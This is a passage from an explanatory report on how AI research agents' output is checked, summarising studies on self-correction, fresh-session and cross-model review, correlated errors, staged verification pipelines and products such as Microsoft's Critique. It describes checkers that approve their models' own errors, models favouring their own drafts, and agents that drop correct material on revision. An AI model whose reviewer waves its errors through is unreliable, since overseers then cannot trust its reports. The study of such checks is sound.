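| Same model, same session | The request, the notes, the argument, the draft and any pages still in the context | Faulty notes, early guesses, and false beliefs from training |
| Same model, fresh session | The draft and whatever else the program sends | False beliefs from training, and errors in any sources it receives |
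| Another model | The draft and whatever else the program sends | False beliefs common to many models, and errors in any sources it receives |

When the model reviews its work in the same session, it treats the faulty note as evidence. A fresh session doesn't contain the note, but if the program sends only the draft, it also lacks the manufacturer's page with the test conditions, so the reviewer can do little more than notice that 250 km is a lot for January. Leaving out the conversation removes one cause of shared errors, but unless the program also sends the sources, it removes evidence that could expose those errors.

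### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the simplest kind of review. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with that feedback in its context. It received no outside information about whether its answer was right.

| Model and type of question | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews |
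|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per set, so drops of two or three points could be due to chance. But no model improved on any set, and some of the drops were very large. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

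Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Under that rule the model never revises a correct answer, so even random second guesses would raise the score on multiple-choice questions.

Another reported gain arose because the first request was vague. In a writing task with set requirements, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When the researchers put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A city that cares about January temperatures should say so in its request rather than rely on a reviewer to raise it.

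The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available. More recent work separates noticing that an answer is wrong from finding and fixing the mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time. To correct an answer, a model identified the first faulty step and restarted from the step before it.

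When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, this method gave what they call a self-correction lift of 15–31%. It corrected about a third more wrong solutions than the same procedure applied to unbroken text. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole answer. Samanta and colleagues still attribute most failures of self-correction to the judging step, because a model that accepts a wrong answer may never try to repair it, even if it could.

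### Answering check questions without the draft in view

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, turns the review into a set of smaller questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model do all the work:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its facts.
3. It answers those questions.
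4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

The versions differ in step 3. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in the same text, where it can still see the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that omits the draft, and in the factored version, it answers each question in its own prompt. In a further version, the model also compares each answer with the draft in a separate step before revising.

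The table gives results for Llama 65B without web search. The list columns show the share of listed names that were correct, and the last column shows the share of facts in biographies that an automatic checker marked as supported.

| Version | Draft in view when answering? | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | – | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | Yes | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
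| Two-step | No | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | No | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | Only for the comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Every version that hid the draft from the model beat the joint version, which fits the idea that a model tends to repeat mistakes it can see. In the biographies, however, hiding the draft added only 2.9 percentage points, while explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added another 7.7, so a reviewer that answers the right questions without seeing the draft still has to make that comparison afterwards.

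Much of the improvement came from deletion. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these totals by the supported shares gives about 9.3 supported facts before the review and 8.8 after it, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. That is a good trade for a biography, but in a bus report, deleting the one correct sentence about the grid connection could do more harm than leaving in several wrong details.

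On the harder lists, the factored version also scored higher with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). With only 55 lists, the difference may be chance, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with claims phrased as yes-or-no questions, whether the claims were right or wrong. "How far did the buses run in January?" is therefore a safer check question than "Did the buses run 250 km in January?"

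### Overlooking an error or defending it

A model may miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't examine its own text as it would someone else's. Tsui (2025) separated these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with that statement, it ended the reply without correcting it.

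Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer after its own error compared with after the user's. If the rate falls from 80% to 28%, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

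These figures are for planted errors and overstate how much a change of session would help. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with others'. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of non-reasoning models by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show self-correction unless a reasoning model wrote them. If Tsui is right, a fresh session would help most current research agents less than one would expect from the 64.5% figure, because they use reasoning models.

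A model could also detect the flaw and still defend its draft. Earlier studies of self-preference found that models favour their own text when they judge quality, and that repeated self-revision strengthens this bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tests for the same bias on tasks where a program can check whether a correction is right.

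Guey and Bougault used drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing only in capital letters, and edits that a program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a fresh session. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test found no sign that models were more likely than others to reject valid edits to their own drafts. However, Guey and Bougault say that a sample this small can't exclude effects below about 13 points.

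The outside reviewers differed greatly in strictness, which weakens the comparison. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they judged, while the rate for models reviewing their own drafts stayed near 15%. A strict outside reviewer can hide a model's bias in judging its own draft. Guey and Bougault also chose mid-tier models, because stronger ones make too few mistakes of this kind.

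Their result is consistent with the earlier findings, since accepting a correction is a different task from finding the error or rating a text's quality. If a bus engineer points out that 250 km is the mild-day figure, the agent will probably accept the correction. But it might still overrate its own argument for electric buses, because no program can determine how good that argument is.

### Does a fresh session find more errors?

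Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews by the same model in old and new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, and had the same model review every document three times under each of four conditions.

A program matched the problems in each review to the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them:

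F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The published figures are averages over separate reviews, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

| Review | What the model sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The document | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The document and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
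| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the fresh session's advantage over the second same-session review is robust (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session scored 37.2% in the first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and in the second run the single same-session review scored higher, at 28.6%.

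These numbers come from the second version of the paper, which withdrew several claims. The first version tested only the first run for significance and stated that the fresh session did better in all three runs. It also reported advantages over a single same-session review for particular kinds of document and error. While checking the records, Song found that 92% of the problem descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output, so Song excluded the run. Its F1 was only 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session significantly better than all three alternatives.

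The remaining same-model records don't include the model's raw output either. The fresh sessions also mostly produced reviews in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean, which makes them harder to compare. Writing in English may have helped the model reason, but the matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings in English.

The low recall probably matters more to the city than the differences between reviewers. The fresh session found little more than a quarter of the planted errors, far below the 70% in the earlier worked example of a checker. Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a manuscript.

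Fresh sessions also reviewed the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session focused on references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the earlier review had missed. The first published version still attributed figures to Tsui's paper that don't appear in it. Even in a fresh session, a reviewer has to open the cited work to find such a mistake.

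### Research agents that revise their own reports

A research agent can search again after a review, but the models in the experiments above could not. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. The researchers gave 50 research tasks to an open-source agent system, using three different models in turn. Experts had written scoring criteria for every task, about 2,000 in total, covering facts, depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

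In one condition, the agent received the question, its first report and a general instruction to review and improve the report. In the other, it received guidance on gaps in its research. Another model wrote this guidance after seeing which criteria the report met and missed. The guidance named two or three themes to investigate further and the kinds of source to look for, without repeating the criteria. The table shows changes in a weighted score out of 100.

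| Model | First report | Change after self-review | Change after guidance | Further change after more guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

When the agents reviewed their own reports, they gained nearly as many criteria as they lost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 criteria that its first report had missed, but no longer met 198 that the first report had met. GPT-4.1 had a net gain of 13 criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini had a net gain of 62. All three agents did more research than in the first round, but they didn't direct it at the gaps in their reports.

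The review instruction started a new cycle of planning, searching and writing, with the old report as input but without the agent's earlier searches and notes. The poor result is therefore a reason to be cautious about fresh sessions too, since an agent doesn't learn what is missing just because its old context is removed.

With guidance, the agents met 35–40% of the criteria they had missed. In a task on detecting deepfakes, the first report covered the law only in general terms. After guidance to consult the legislation, the agent found the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and its compliance date, and this and other improvements raised the score from 50 to 79. Guidance couldn't help when the agent failed to find the evidence. In a task on a company's accounts, the agent declared a quarterly figure unavailable, which caused several calculations to fail, and the score fell from 14.0 to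 10.1.

The size of these gains is weak evidence of what an ordinary reviewer could achieve, because the guidance came from a model that knew the scoring results. The city's question has no scoring results. A bus engineer who notices that the report leaves out the depot could give similar guidance on that point, but would miss other gaps.

Revision also removed satisfactory material. In the last round, GPT-4.1 lost 23.6% of the criteria it had previously met, and only 27% of its earlier citations reappeared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its citations and lost 9.0% of its criteria, but it used far more computation. According to Sabharwal and colleagues, agents in an earlier study, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), made most of the specific additions requested but often lost satisfactory content. The agents in the newer study rewrote the whole report each time. If the only problem is the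 range figure, changing just that figure and the conclusions that depend on it is safer than rewriting the report.

### Checkers from the same or another model family

Some products, including Microsoft's Critique, use a different model as the reviewer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied when this is worthwhile in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They used nine sets of questions with known answers and had 37 open models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

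The study measures a checker by how much it would improve the results if the author kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Let p be the share of the author's answers that are right, a the share of right answers the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

gain = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b) − p.

A checker that accepts nearly all right answers can still be of little use if it also accepts most wrong ones. Suppose an author is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers. If it also accepts 70% of the wrong ones, 66% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 percentage points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points.

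Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model from a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones.

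Bias toward familiar reasoning is only one possible cause. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem has less to gain from checking it again. The mix of models that wrote the solutions may also matter. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from checking itself, while the other families included weak models that made many obvious mistakes.

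Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They were smallest for questions that depend on factual knowledge, because a checker that lacks the relevant fact can't detect the error. Many claims in a research report depend on such knowledge. The models in the study had no web search, but a checker that can look up winter trials has a better chance of catching these errors.

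*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a pilot with 100 problems, fits this pattern but can't confirm it. A reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and self-review raised it by 6, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.238). Another reviewer didn't change any final answers, so adding a reviewer doesn't always improve accuracy.

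*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the experiment with the 150 planted errors to models from other companies. The table compares them with the fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6. Every reviewer in the table received only the document.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the author | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 also scored highest, at 32.3%, when it received the original request, but neither of its leads over Claude was statistically significant. Every review by an outside model scored higher than every same-model review on the tutorials, but on code, a fresh session of the model that wrote it did best.

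One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 in that run, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 documents with complete data, one review by each model found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

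An outside model can raise false alarms because of its own training. A keyword search put 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms in this category, and most of these claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. An older model reviewing the bus report might similarly claim that a bus released this year doesn't exist.

### How often models make the same mistake

The two reviewers also missed many of the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 (150 × 94/150 × 86/150). The correlation between their misses was about 0.31, so the second model was useful but not independent.

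Changing only the session made less difference. Two fresh sessions of Claude shared on average 52% of the errors that either found, and a fresh session shared 60% with a same-session review. Claude's fresh sessions shared 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song sees no clear sign that a new context changed which errors Claude found. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so these figures are only suggestive.

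None of the reviewers was good at finding omissions. The outside models that received the request found 14–21% of them and Claude's fresh session found 19%, although the same reviewers found 35–58% of factual errors. If a section on the grid connection were missing, all of these reviewers would probably overlook it.

Larger comparisons confirm that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

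Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two accurate models that both answer a question correctly count as sharing an error if the key is wrong. But shared errors also affect checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company.

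The 60% applies only when the checker is also wrong, so the chance that a checker approves an error is lower. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often two models fail on the same question and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose a checker would be wrong about half of the claims that the author gets wrong, and would make the same mistake in 60% of those cases. It would then confirm 30% of the author's errors. In another 20%, the two would be wrong in different ways, and the city would at least get a warning from their disagreement.

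Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine model judges from seven families was worth only about two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between every pair of judges would produce that result.

Models with unrelated training can also make the same error because they read the same page, such as the manufacturer's brochure. To guard against this, the city could give two reviewers different material. One would receive the draft and its cited pages, and could see that the range came from a test on a mild day. The other would receive only the question of how far such buses run in January, search for its own evidence, and then compare its answer with the draft. This combination covers both misread and misleading sources, but none of these studies tested it.

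## Research systems with checks between stages

In the earlier four-job calculation, checking after every job did better than a single, equally good check at the end. Some research systems start each stage only after a program or a model has accepted the previous stage's output.

### The procedure step by step

The algorithm below combines features of several published systems. None of the studies covered here tested the whole combination, so the evidence for it comes from tests of its parts.

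1. Plan. One call reads the request and writes down its restrictions, the sub-questions, how they depend on one another, and which answers would change the advice.
2. Plan check. A program looks for structural faults such as circular dependencies. A fresh session writes its own sub-questions from the request and then compares them with the plan. If something is missing, go back to step 1.
3. Research. For each sub-question whose dependencies are settled, a separate call searches and proposes an answer, with the passages that support it.
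4. Source check. A checker decides whether those passages answer that sub-question. If they don't, go back to step 3 with the reason. After a fixed number of attempts, mark the sub-question as unresolved.
5. Interpretation. One call turns the accepted answers into claims and notes what each claim relies on.
6. Claim check. A checker looks for evidence for and against each important claim. If a claim fails, reopen it and every claim that relies on it. If it failed because nobody asked a necessary sub-question, go back to step 1.
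7. Confidence estimate. A separate step gives each surviving claim a probability, using the methods described earlier.
8. Report. Write the advice, with the claims and their probabilities, the unresolved sub-questions and the value judgements.

In the bus case, the source check is the first chance to catch the range error. The sub-question is how far the buses run in January, but the cited passage gives a range of 250 km on a mild day. The checker rejects the answer and reports this mismatch. The system then searches for a winter trial, and no later step uses the 250 km figure.

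| Check | What it sees | What it must not see | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | The request in its original wording and, after writing its own list, the plan | The planner's reasons for its choices | The planner adds or rewords sub-questions before any search starts |
| Source check | One sub-question, its restrictions, the proposed answer and the cited passages in full | The researcher's notes and any expected recommendation | The researcher searches again; after the last attempt, the report lists the sub-question as unresolved |
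| Claim check | One claim, its evidence, the restrictions that apply, and a search tool | The rest of the argument and the draft | The claim and those that rely on it reopen, and other work stands |
| Confidence estimate | The claim, the evidence on both sides, the check results and past outcomes for similar claims | The finished prose, which can make a weak claim look convincing | The report states that the evidence is too thin for a probability, and the advice doesn't rely on the claim |

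*Apodex 1.1* (2026), the developer's report on one agent system, argues for keeping the checker's view this narrow but does not measure the effect of doing so. A checker that reads the author's whole record tends to adopt the author's assumptions, while one that solves the whole problem again can add a second set of mistakes. Apodex's checkers therefore receive a single claim, its evidence and the requirement it has to meet, and they try to refute the claim. A failed check reopens one item on a shared task list.

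*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) reports tests of DeepVerifier, a checker that examined the records of an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepVerifier broke each check into small questions about likely weak points. Without that step, the checker tended to redo the entire task and make the same reasoning errors as the agent. About 87% of the answers this version flagged were wrong, but it missed many other wrong answers. The full checker's F1 was 12% to 48% higher than that of versions with a part removed.

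Another precaution is to hide the original answer from the checker, as some versions of Chain-of-Verification do. In *MARCH* (2026), the checker works out the answers again from the source documents alone. Hiding the answer removes its influence, but a model can still misread the same material and repeat its mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined 1,503 wrong answers to questions about medical images. When the model answered these questions again without seeing its old answers, it got only 125 right (8%). In 1,138 cases (76%), it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

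### A consistent report on the wrong question

A reviewer who reads only the author's evidence can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but not whether the author looked for the right evidence. Suppose one city asks whether electric buses can serve its routes from a new depot, and another asks whether they can do so from its existing depot. Both receive the same notes and the same draft, which concludes that the buses can serve the routes from a new depot. The draft answers only the first city's question, but a reviewer who sees only the notes and the draft has no basis for judging the two cases differently.

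Rasheed and colleagues describe a case of this kind from The AI Scientist. The plan called for testing a setting at several values. Later changes to the code left only one value in the test, but the paper still described the broader test. The code ran correctly and the paper matched the plan, so a reviewer could have found the mistake only by comparing the plan with the code that ran. A second reviewer or a debate doesn't help if everyone works from the same mistaken measure of success.

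Giving the reviewer the original request solves the problem of the two depots, but finding the missing grid connection still takes knowledge from outside the project. Outside material also helped the system for reviewing scientific papers described in *FactReview* (2026). Removing the step that compares a paper's claims with other literature reduced the share of known problems the system found by 14.6 percentage points, a larger drop than removing any other check caused.

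### Checking answers before later steps use them

Programs can do part of the source check with little computation. *MuninAI* stores every note as a record with a claim, a value, a unit, a supporting quotation and a reference, so it can compare all the values filed under one sub-question and flag any that disagree. If one note gives the January range as 250 km and another as 175 km, *MuninAI* can flag the conflict before anyone draws a conclusion from either figure.

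Turali and colleagues combine such rules with a model's judgement. A program first checks that the answer is of the type the plan requires and comes with evidence. A separate agent then accepts the answer only if the evidence supports it and rules out plausible alternatives. In the question about the Camp David Accords, a proposal that Ronald Reagan was president would fail because he wasn't in office when they were signed. When an answer fails, the researcher receives the reason and can try again up to five times.

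On their 150 search questions, this checking raised accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with a version without the verifying agent or the checks on citations and evidence. The retries usually led to new work. Of 101 answers that the checker accepted after an earlier rejection, 77 had a new answer or new sources. The other 24 had the same answer and sources as before, so the checker had apparently just reversed its verdict.

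Retries also use more computation, and allowing more of them did not consistently improve the answers. Turali and colleagues did not test the checks against an equal amount of extra searching, but they did run a similar test for the whole system. Their system got 73.3% of the questions right, and its strongest rival got 57.3%. They then ran the rival eight times per question and took the most common answer, which used 12% more estimated computation than their own system. This raised the rival's score to 64.7%, closing nearly half of the gap. The remaining lead is 13 questions out of 150, and some of that could be chance. Every system used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the lead didn't come from a stronger model doing the checking.

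*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* describes PTAH, a system that writes illustrated reports and checks its work throughout. After planning, its verifier checks whether the plan is properly formatted and covers the query. After research, it checks whether the sources support the claims, the numbers agree and the planned goals have been met. Work that fails goes back to the agent that produced it. Once the writer has a draft, further rounds revise the sections, the images and the report as a whole.

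The researchers removed the verifier and ran the system on 100 tasks. Fourteen runs broke down during planning and 18 during research, which left 68 reports.

| | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 87.5% | 30.3% |
| Effective citations per task | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Searches per task | 12.8 | 5.1 |

The differences are large, but the verifier did several things at once. The planning failures came from unreadable output, repeated text and incorrect tool calls, which a stronger model than Qwen3-32B would produce less often. The verifier's feedback also made the agents search two and a half times as much, and the extra searching alone might have improved the citations. The two columns also cover different sets of tasks, because the second includes only the 68 that finished.

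Better citations also made little difference to the benchmark's overall score for report quality. PTAH scored 45.2, and WebThinker, a single-agent system with a citation accuracy of 61%, scored 45.0. A buyer who compares products by such a score could easily miss the difference in their citations.

### Tracing a claim through the record

When a claim fails a check, the system has to find out what else depends on it. Wang and colleagues, who built TELBench, designed a method called DRIFT for this purpose. It works on a finished research record that someone has divided into spans:

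1. A "Claim Keeper" reads the whole record and lists the claims that affected the agent's decisions. For each one it notes the span that introduced it, the span where it first affected the path to the answer, and the later spans that used it. It also notes whether the agent was only exploring the idea or had committed to it.
2. A "Support Seeker" searches the record for evidence on each important claim and labels the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
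3. A "Dependency Tracer" follows the poorly supported claims through the record. It marks the spans that commit to such a claim, reuse it or put it in the final answer. If the agent dropped the idea, nothing gets marked.

In the bus case, the list would include "the buses run 250 km in January". The support for this claim is weak because the page gives that distance for a mild day. The tracer would mark both the comparison with the routes and the recommendation. The agent can keep its work on the grid connection, which doesn't depend on the range figure.

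Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a single prompt that gave the model the whole record and asked for the error spans. They used 1,000 records and measured first-error accuracy, the share of records in which the method correctly identified the earliest error.

| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, DRIFT | First-error accuracy, single prompt | First-error accuracy, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
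| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

F1 rose by 17 to 33 points. More steps alone don't explain the gain, because the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code scored between 10 points below and 8 points above the single prompt on the same task.

Accuracy at locating the first error stayed below 25%, which limits DRIFT's use for repairs. If the system restarts from the second error, the first one remains in the record. A check after each stage should make the first error easier to find, since an error that appears after an accepted stage probably arose in the work done since then. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues tested only finished records.

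Every record in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm on a sound one. DRIFT also looks for support only inside the record. If a dealer's blog wrongly states that the buses run 250 km in January, and the agent quotes it correctly, DRIFT would still label the claim "direct".

People outside the company that runs an agent often can't do this kind of tracing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

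### Searching beyond the report's own citations

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for the problem of the dealer's blog. DeepFact-Eval tests a claim against whatever literature it can find, whether or not the report cites it:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several different search queries, to cover the relevant documents broadly.
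3. It searches the web and summarises the documents it finds.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

For the range claim, step 2 might turn up a winter trial from another city, and step 4 would include questions about the temperature, the hills and the heaters.

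The test set contained 621 sentences from 15 research reports. A checker had to decide whether each sentence was supported, and a sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it lacked support. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues gave costs only for the methods based on research agents, because the older methods cost very little.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
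|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | – |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | – |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval scored about 25 points higher than the best older fact-checker and 14 points higher than GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the researchers adapted for checking. The older checkers were built for simple facts. They match claims against short search excerpts, and they often answered "unsupported" when none matched. The published scores imply that about 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have beaten all four older checkers.

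The same scores imply that DeepFact-Eval catches about three quarters of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 12% of supported ones. By the break-even rule given earlier, deleting every flagged claim would remove more supported claims than unsupported ones if more than about 86% of a report's claims were supported. A system should therefore recheck the evidence when a claim fails, as the algorithm does, rather than delete the claim automatically.

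The test may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts revised the labels over three rounds after considering objections from automatic checkers, and in two rounds the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can gradually fit a benchmark to the checkers used to challenge it. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time on two older test sets that it had not helped to label. Huang and colleagues estimate its true accuracy there at 94.7% and 93.0%, but they re-examined only the cases where it disagreed with the label, so the re-examination could only raise the estimate.

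A city could check a report's seven main conclusions for about $8, at $1.16 per claim. Checking several hundred sentences would cost hundreds of dollars, so it makes sense to start with the claims that could change the decision.

### A commercial product: Microsoft's Critique

Critique, which Microsoft announced in March 2026, is simpler, with one check near the end. One model plans, searches and writes a draft. A second model assesses the reliability of the sources, looks for gaps and requires evidence for every key claim. It then writes an improved version of the report. The product uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

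Microsoft tested it on a benchmark described in *DRACO* (2026). The benchmark has 100 research tasks based on requests to Perplexity's deep research product. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations. A language model decides whether a report meets each criterion, and

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all positive weights,

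limited to the range from 0 to 100%. Some criteria describe faults, such as dangerous medical advice, and have negative weights.

gauravanand reports two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

| Critique compared with | Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own single-model version | Factual accuracy | +2.58 |
| | Breadth and depth | +3.33 |
| | Presentation | +3.04 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | Overall score | +7.0 |

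Only the comparison with Microsoft's own single-model version gives much evidence about the effect of adding a reviewer. Microsoft's and Perplexity's products also differ in search tools, instructions and models, and *DRACO* warns against crediting such a gap to any one component. If the gain in citation quality was similar to the other three gains, the single-model version already led Perplexity by about 4 points, and the reviewer accounts for less than half of the 7.0-point lead.

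The gains over the single-model version are very unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft ran every task five times, and each gain was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The improvement was significant in eight of ten subject areas. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and it did not report a single-model run with the same amount of computation, so the first model might have gained as much from more time to search and revise. The reviewer also rewrote the report, so the gains could come from catching errors or from a second round of writing.

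The judge was another model, GPT-5.2, and the scores depend on which model judges. GPT-5.2 gave Perplexity's system 50.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 70.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5%. All three ranked it first, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 with web search ranged from 5.4 to 10.7 points, so a gain of 3 points could be noticeably larger or smaller with another judge. GPT-5.2 also comes from one of the companies whose models Critique uses, and it may score those models' writing too highly.

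The benchmark's "factual accuracy" score mostly measures whether a report contains the expected facts. On average, a task has about 20 criteria for correct facts the report should contain and only 0.4 for false statements it should avoid. A report can gain points by adding a missing figure while keeping a false claim that no criterion covers, so the 2.58 points don't mean that 2.58% fewer claims were false. Microsoft didn't measure calibration, so the results give a city no reason to trust a stated "85% confident" more when it comes from Critique.

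### People as checkers

Even experts find it hard to check a report alone. Huang and colleagues recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise to judge claims from reports on their own specialities. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers. The team had inserted an error, such as a false citation or a reversal of cause and effect, in 120 of them, and the other 23 were sound. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

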